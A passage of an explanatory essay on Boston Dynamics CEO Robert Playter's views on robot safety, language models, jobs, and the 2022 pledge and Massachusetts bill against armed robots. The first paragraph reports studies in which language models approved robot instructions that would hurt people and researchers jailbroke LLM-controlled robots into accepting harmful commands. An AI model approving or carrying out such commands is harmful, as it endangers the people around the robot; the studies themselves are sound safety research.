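The check also assumes that the person giving the order wants something harmless. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge instructions for robots. Models approved some that would seriously hurt people, such as taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2024) got past the safeguards of three systems, including a commercial robot dog, and got them to accept harmful commands. In Playter's terms, a robot that carried out such an order would pass the check, because it did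 what someone asked. Neither study tested Atlas, and a robot that accepts only a short list of factory tasks is much harder to misuse in this way.

Playter's contrast between machines and software has also weakened. If Boston Dynamics can copy a new skill to every Atlas, it can copy a mistake just as quickly. The damage would be limited to places that have an Atlas, which are very few in 2026, but it would spread more widely with the tens of thousands that Hyundai wants.

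Certification is also harder for humanoids than for older machines. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe is to keep people away from it and cut the power if they come too close. This stops a robot arm, but it makes a balancing humanoid fall over. A 90 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 90 cm releases about 800 joules, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from four metres. In 2025 an International Organization for Standardization working group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

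Playter acknowledged to Fridman that Boston Dynamics relied on "a little bit of standoff distance" to stop its robots from pinching people's fingers, and that it would have to solve the pinching problem before selling robots to homes with children. Factories have the same problem if robots are to work "next to us", as he had promised on *60 Minutes*. His experience with certified machines is a good reason to think engineers can make humanoids safe, but it does not show that they already have.

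### Language models and consciousness

Playter was surprised by how far language models had come by 2023 and was a little nervous about them, mainly because people could use them to spread disinformation. He was less worried about learning algorithms in robots, for the reasons above.

He described a language model as "a very elaborate word completion", produced by a kind of statistical averaging, and doubted that this had anything to do with consciousness. He argued that a statement may appear only once on the internet and still be true, and that averaging it with a false one doesn't produce something moderately true. He also thought emotions were a different kind of knowledge from the kind these models have.

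He said he was no expert on consciousness and did not know much about how the models work. His description of them as averaging is wrong. A language model uses all the preceding text to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is, and it can produce a correct answer that appears nowhere in its training data. He was right to worry about falsehoods in the data. Neither his argument nor this correction settles whether a model could be conscious.

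Playter considered consciousness a remote prospect for his own robots and said that people saw emotions in them that weren't there. Speech will probably make this more common. In the week of the interview, he had watched a demonstration in which Levatas, a software partner, connected a language tool to Spot so that people could give it spoken commands. Fridman wanted a Spot that would be a friend and predicted that the company would end up making one. Playter thought it probably wouldn't, because most companies that had started with a cute social robot had not survived. But he was curious what would happen once an AI could remember a person and give them the "warm feeling that you connected".

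### Jobs and wages

Playter acknowledged that robots would take over some work. He told Fridman that people would one day look back at workers unloading trailers by hand and ask why anyone did it that way. He told PwC that Stretch was a "labor enhancer" that would not replace most jobs. The people who used to do the unloading would manage the robots, he said, which would be easy enough to operate without an advanced degree. He expected robots to make people's lives "more fulfilled and productive".

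Running the robots may take far fewer workers than the robots replace. In 2021 Playter told CBS News about a future job he called the robot wrangler, someone who would run five to ten robots at a time. The logistics company DHL has since ordered more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots, according to Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future*. If each one does the work of only one person, 100 to 200 wranglers could run robots doing the work of 1,000 unloaders. That assumption is cautious, since Boston Dynamics said a Stretch could move 800 boxes an hour for up to 16 hours. The remaining unloaders would have to find different work, in the warehouse or elsewhere, unless the number of boxes grew enormously.

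Playter also said that customers typically get their money back in about two years. Some of the savings may come from fewer injuries or faster unloading, but it would be hard to save that much without paying for fewer hours of human work per box.

Playter's best reply to the fear of losing work to robots was that many of the jobs they would do were vacant. Customers told him "over and over again" that they could not fill them, and companies in Europe worried about finding enough people to keep goods moving. A robot that fills a vacant job does not immediately put anyone out of work. But he overstated the cause of the shortage when he said that the developed world was losing population quickly, which was true of Japan but not of the United States. Such jobs are also usually hard to fill at the wage offered. A shortage gives the remaining workers a chance to ask for higher pay, and a robot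 reduces that chance even if it replaces no one.

Playter compared the change to farming, where machines replaced hand tools and "nobody has really regretted that transformation". Few people today would want to go back. But farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent a century later, and much of the benefit went to people born after the jobs had gone.

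Research on industrial robots partly supports him. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found no overall loss of jobs in Germany, because growth in services made up for losses in manufacturing. Many German factory workers moved to a different job with the same employer, much as Playter predicted for warehouses, but fewer young people entered factory work. Both studies cover fixed industrial robots from before the current humanoids, so they show what can happen but don't forecast the effects of Atlas.

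The difference between the two countries suggests that the outcome depends on employers and labour institutions as well as on the machine. The Hyundai Motor union in South Korea took the same view in early 2026, when it objected to Hyundai bringing Atlas into its factories without the union's agreement. Atlas is not due to start regular factory work until 2028, which leaves time to negotiate. Playter's assurance that existing workers will run the robots could only be a prediction, because the customer decides who keeps a job, but Hyundai could write it into a labour agreement.

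## The 2022 pledge against armed robots, and police and military use

Playter accepted only one fear as real, that people would arm the robots they bought, and it prompted the open letter of 6 October 2022. Boston Dynamics and the five other organisations titled the letter "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Seitz reported in *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun* that the company had banned customers from arming Spot since its commercial launch in 2020, so the letter changed little for Boston Dynamics' own robots. It mattered more because other robot makers, including a direct competitor in China, publicly made the same promise and joined in asking governments for a law.

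### What the signatories promised

The competitor was Unitree Robotics, which sells cheap quadrupeds. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid for warehouses, the Swiss company ANYbotics makes inspection quadrupeds, and the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics is known for wheeled research robots. Open Robotics maintained the Robot Operating System, free software that many robots run on.

The signatories wrote that a few people had publicised "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots". They named nobody, but there were recent examples. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let internet users fire it around a gallery. In July 2022 a video spread of a small robot dog firing a submachine gun strapped to its back. Seitz read the passage as criticism of Ghost Robotics, a US company whose quadruped had appeared with a gun at the US Army's annual conference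 in 2021. That reading is doubtful, because Playter blamed "individuals" in an emailed statement to Axios, and a defence supplier's product at an arms show doesn't fit the description "makeshift".

In the pledge's central promise, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* printed in full, the signatories said they would not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and would not support others in doing so. The promise makes no exception for armies or police, so a signatory that sold an armed quadruped to its own government would break the pledge.

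The remaining promises are weaker. The companies promised to review how customers planned to use the robots, but only "when possible". A buyer could get around this by misleading the seller about those plans, as Boston Dynamics complained the collective MSCHF had already done. A review was nearly impossible for Open Robotics, because anyone can download its software without asking.

They also promised to explore technical features that could reduce the risk, but set no deadline and did not commit to installing any. Such a feature is hard to design. A robot can sense extra weight, but a rifle weighs less than the arm Boston Dynamics sells for Spot, so weight alone does not identify the load. Software that recognised a gun on camera would need a view of the robot's back, and an owner could cover the lens.

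The letter then calls on policymakers to prohibit misuse, and on everyone else in robotics to make similar pledges. But the signatories were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so their complaint does not cover missiles, military drones or older police robots. In 2016, for example, police in Dallas killed a gunman by detonating explosives carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. The companies did not say whether they would object to police doing this again.

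Playter's main reason was to protect the public trust that he thought his industry depended on. He told Axios that keeping it required a policy against "bad actors". That is also why he wanted competitors to sign. Most people cannot tell one robot dog from another, so if any company's quadruped shoots someone, every company that sells quadrupeds loses trust, including those that refused to arm theirs.

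A ban on all weapons is also easy to apply, because a salesperson does not have to decide whether a particular police force or kind of gun is acceptable. The ban is less helpful when the robot carries no weapon but works beside armed people.

### Enforcing the ban

Boston Dynamics gives the pledge legal force for Spot through the contract of sale. Its *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibits "intentional use of the Product to harm or intimidate any person or animal". The same clause prohibits using Spot "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon", which would cover a robot carrying a gun that a person fires remotely.

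A customer who breaks this rule loses the warranty. The software licence ends "automatically and immediately", and Boston Dynamics "may disable some or all Product functionality". The contract normally caps what either side can claim from the other, but the cap does not apply to a prohibited use. The customer also agrees to cover claims by people the robot injures during such use.

These remedies mainly deter customers who need continuing support, such as a police department that wants repairs and updates for its robot. Someone planning an attack needs the robot to work only once, so losing the warranty would not matter to them. Disabling the robot would stop them only if the company found out in time and could access its software.

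The ban does not seem to have changed since the letter. In a post published with the letter, Boston Dynamics said its terms forbade customers to use the robots as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate people or animals. The current version, which dates from December 2025, when Playter was still in charge, covers the same uses. Boston Dynamics was still using it in September 2026, six months after he left.

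In October 2022, according to Seitz, Boston Dynamics promised on its website to "not sell to nor partner with" anyone who wanted to use its robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems. By December 2025, the company had replaced "sell to" with "authorize" in its *Ethical Principles*. The new verb covers people who already own a robot or got one from a dealer, but it drops the plain promise to refuse a sale. The company also replaced its statement that it strictly prohibited harm and intimidation with a promise of "appropriate measures to mitigate that misuse", although the full prohibition remains in the contract.

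The contract is weaker on targeting, which it does not list among the prohibited uses and covers only by requiring customers to follow the ethical principles. If a Spot picked out people for soldiers to shoot, Boston Dynamics could argue that the robot was enabling a weapon, and the customer could answer that it was only a camera.

### Police and military customers

The New York Police Department leased a Spot under a $94,000 contract and ended the contract early in 2021, after videos of the robot at a public housing project caused an outcry. Two years later Mayor Eric Adams brought Spot back, and the city bought two for about $750,000. Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using the robot.

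The company attaches extra conditions to these sales. A US police force must write a policy for using Spot and publish its provisions before the first robot arrives. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. Officers must take a basic training course, and the force must review a communications strategy with the company. The last condition fits Playter's concern with trust and may also reflect what happened in New York. But apart from the ban on weapons and harm, each force decides under the contract what its policy permits.

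Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* raised the most difficult objection within days of the letter. Videos from 2019 showed a Spot in Massachusetts opening a door with its arm. If police sent it to open someone's front door and then shot an innocent man inside, the robot would have helped bring about the shooting without carrying a weapon. Gizmodo asked whether such police work conflicted with the company's principles. A spokesperson listed uses such as gas detection and search and rescue, but did not answer directly.

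Boston Dynamics generally replies that distance protects people. It maintains in its *FAQ* that police who can look into a dangerous place remotely make better decisions and can "de-escalate conflict". An officer who is not in the room has no need to shoot in self-defence. In March 2024, Massachusetts State Police sent a Spot called Roscoe into a house on Cape Cod where an armed man had barricaded himself. He shot the robot three times, and police later arrested him. State police said the robot might have kept an officer out of an exchange of gunfire.

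The incident supports the company's argument as it applies to a standoff already under way. It does not show how the number of raids changes once entering a building is safer for the police. A force might use the extra distance to wait and talk, or it might go into homes that it would previously have left alone. Testing this would require comparing similar operations with and without the robot, and counting how often police entered as well as how often they fired. Boston Dynamics cites no such comparison. The contract also bans intimidation, but a person who finds a police robot in the hallway may well be frightened, even if it is there only to look.

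Military customers raise the same problem. US Marines tested an earlier, heavier Spot at Quantico, Virginia, in 2015. In 2021 students at a French army school used a Spot in combat exercises, running each mission first without robots and then with them. The robots slowed the soldiers down, but one student told the newspaper Ouest-France that he had "died" in the exercise without a robot and survived when one scouted ahead. A promise to review customers' plans is of limited use when a distributor supplies the robot. Boston Dynamics told The Verge that a European distributor had supplied this Spot and that the company had not known about the exercise beforehand.

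The company accepts military work "only in non-weaponized applications", and gives inspection, rescue and logistics as examples. Gizmodo raised a difficult logistics case, a Spot that carries ammunition to a rifleman. That robot would be carrying supplies, which the company approves, but also enabling a weapon, which it prohibits. The question is not far-fetched, since the company built its earlier BigDog and LS3 robots to carry soldiers' loads.

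The pledge still has substance. A robot that scouts a building leaves the decision to fire with a person who is present and answerable for it, whereas an armed robot lets someone shoot from a distance at no risk to themselves. That difference is a good reason to refuse to arm robots. But Boston Dynamics remains involved in what its police and military customers do, although Playter's language of helpful robots sometimes made it sound uninvolved.

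### Armed robots since the letter

Among the signatories, Unitree has raised the most doubt about the pledge. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reported that Chinese state television had shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying People's Liberation Army troops on an exercise. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military, which may be true, since the army could have bought the robot through another company and fitted the gun itself. But the footage shows that signing the pledge did not prevent Unitree's robots from being armed.

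Unitree's low prices make the problem worse. Its Go2 quadruped went on sale in 2023 for $1,600, a small fraction of what a Spot costs. Boston Dynamics can talk to a buyer who is spending $100,000, but a company selling thousands of cheap robots cannot investigate every customer. In 2024 the American company Throwflame began selling what appears to be a modified Unitree robot dog with a flamethrower on its back.

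Martina also reported that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US military, much as Boston Dynamics had relied on military money for its early machines. Knowledge of how to build a good quadruped is now widespread, and a pledge by some manufacturers does not change that. Ghost Robotics, which never signed the pledge, told TechCrunch that it would not dictate how government customers used its robots and that it sold only to the United States and its allies.

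Two other signatories soon had new owners. Alphabet's robot software company Intrinsic bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics in December 2022, and Rockwell Automation, a US maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. The letter has no procedure for a change of ownership, no body to investigate complaints, and no penalty for breaking the pledge.

Boston Dynamics has a similar complication within its own corporate group. In *Robotics industry takes a stand*, written for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Catherine Connolly welcomed the letter as a sign that technology companies saw the danger. But she pointed out that it covered only general-purpose robots, and that Hyundai Rotem, another Hyundai company, was developing a legged robot with "unmanned weapon systems". Hyundai Rotem had described a second military robot, with wheels on its legs, as based on Spot.

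The evidence Connolly cited does not show a breach, because the robot described as having weapons was not the one linked to Spot. Boston Dynamics' pledge does not bind its parent, Hyundai, either. But if Hyundai Rotem put Boston Dynamics' software into an armed machine, that would break the promise not to support others in arming robots. Hyundai, which owns a weapons maker, will soon own all of Boston Dynamics, so Playter's successor, Prasad, has less independence from it than the pledge's wording might suggest.

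Connolly concluded that states needed binding rules to keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. Those rules would cover only part of what worried Playter, since a person can aim and fire a gun on a robot dog by remote control. Such rules still do not exist. After a United Nations conference on the subject in November 2026, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that experts had warned that few regulations existed.

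### The Massachusetts bill

Boston Dynamics also sought a law in its home state. Wessling (2023), in *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*, reported in September 2023 that Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore had filed a bill to ban making, selling or operating armed robots and drones. The company and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, supported the bill. Brendan Schulman, the company's head of policy, said Boston Dynamics had helped develop it. He testified for it that November, according to MassRobotics, a robotics industry organisation that also backed the bill.

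The first version of the bill set fines of $5,000 to $25,000. It exempted the US military and its contractors, police disposing of explosives, and companies with a waiver to test ways of preventing weaponization. The legislature did not pass it, and Moore filed it again in 2025. At a hearing that July, Kelly Peterson, a lawyer for Boston Dynamics, told legislators about people who mounted machine guns on robot dogs and sold robots with flamethrowers (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*).

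The House of Representatives passed a rewritten version with far heavier penalties by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Under this version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, a first offender would serve at least 18 months, a fourth conviction would bring 10 to 15 years in state prison, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue. The bill's definition of a weapon may not cover flamethrowers, however. It covers devices "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", and sellers usually present flamethrowers as tools for burning brush or melting snow.

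The bill's exemptions include the Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard, and defence companies working under a Pentagon contract. The state attorney general could also grant waivers for education, entertainment, and research on preventing weaponization. The bill is looser than the pledge in that it would let a contractor build an armed quadruped in Massachusetts for the Army, something Boston Dynamics has promised not to do.

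The police exemption is narrower than some coverage suggested. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reported that police could use weaponized robots for bomb disposal or "imminent threats". Under the bill's text, when there is an imminent threat to life, police could use an armed robot only for "the destruction of property", such as blowing open a door to reach a hostage. The exemption would not cover using a robot to kill a suspect, as the Dallas police did in 2016. The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, to use a robot to physically restrain a person.

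H.5444 gives less protection against police use of unarmed robots than the bills before it. The 2023 and 2025 versions required police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property where an officer would need one. In H.5444, the House narrowed that rule to robots with a weapon or a disrupter, a device for breaking bombs apart. The duty to report each use every quarter also covers only those robots. An ordinary Spot with a camera and an arm falls outside both rules, although the US Constitution's limits on searches would still apply.

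The police exemption can determine whether a bill like this becomes law. In California, both chambers of the legislature passed a similar bill without opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He thought it would restrict useful police work with robots too much, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026).

The Massachusetts bill then stalled. It went to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, with no Senate vote. The formal session had ended on 31 July. Progressive Mass' *What Happened on the Last Day of the Formal Legislative Session?* (2026) did not list it among the main bills still in negotiation, but did list an economic development bill that Mintz had identified as a possible vehicle for it. Legislators have until 5 January 2027 to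 pass H.5444. If they do not, its supporters will have to file it for a third time.
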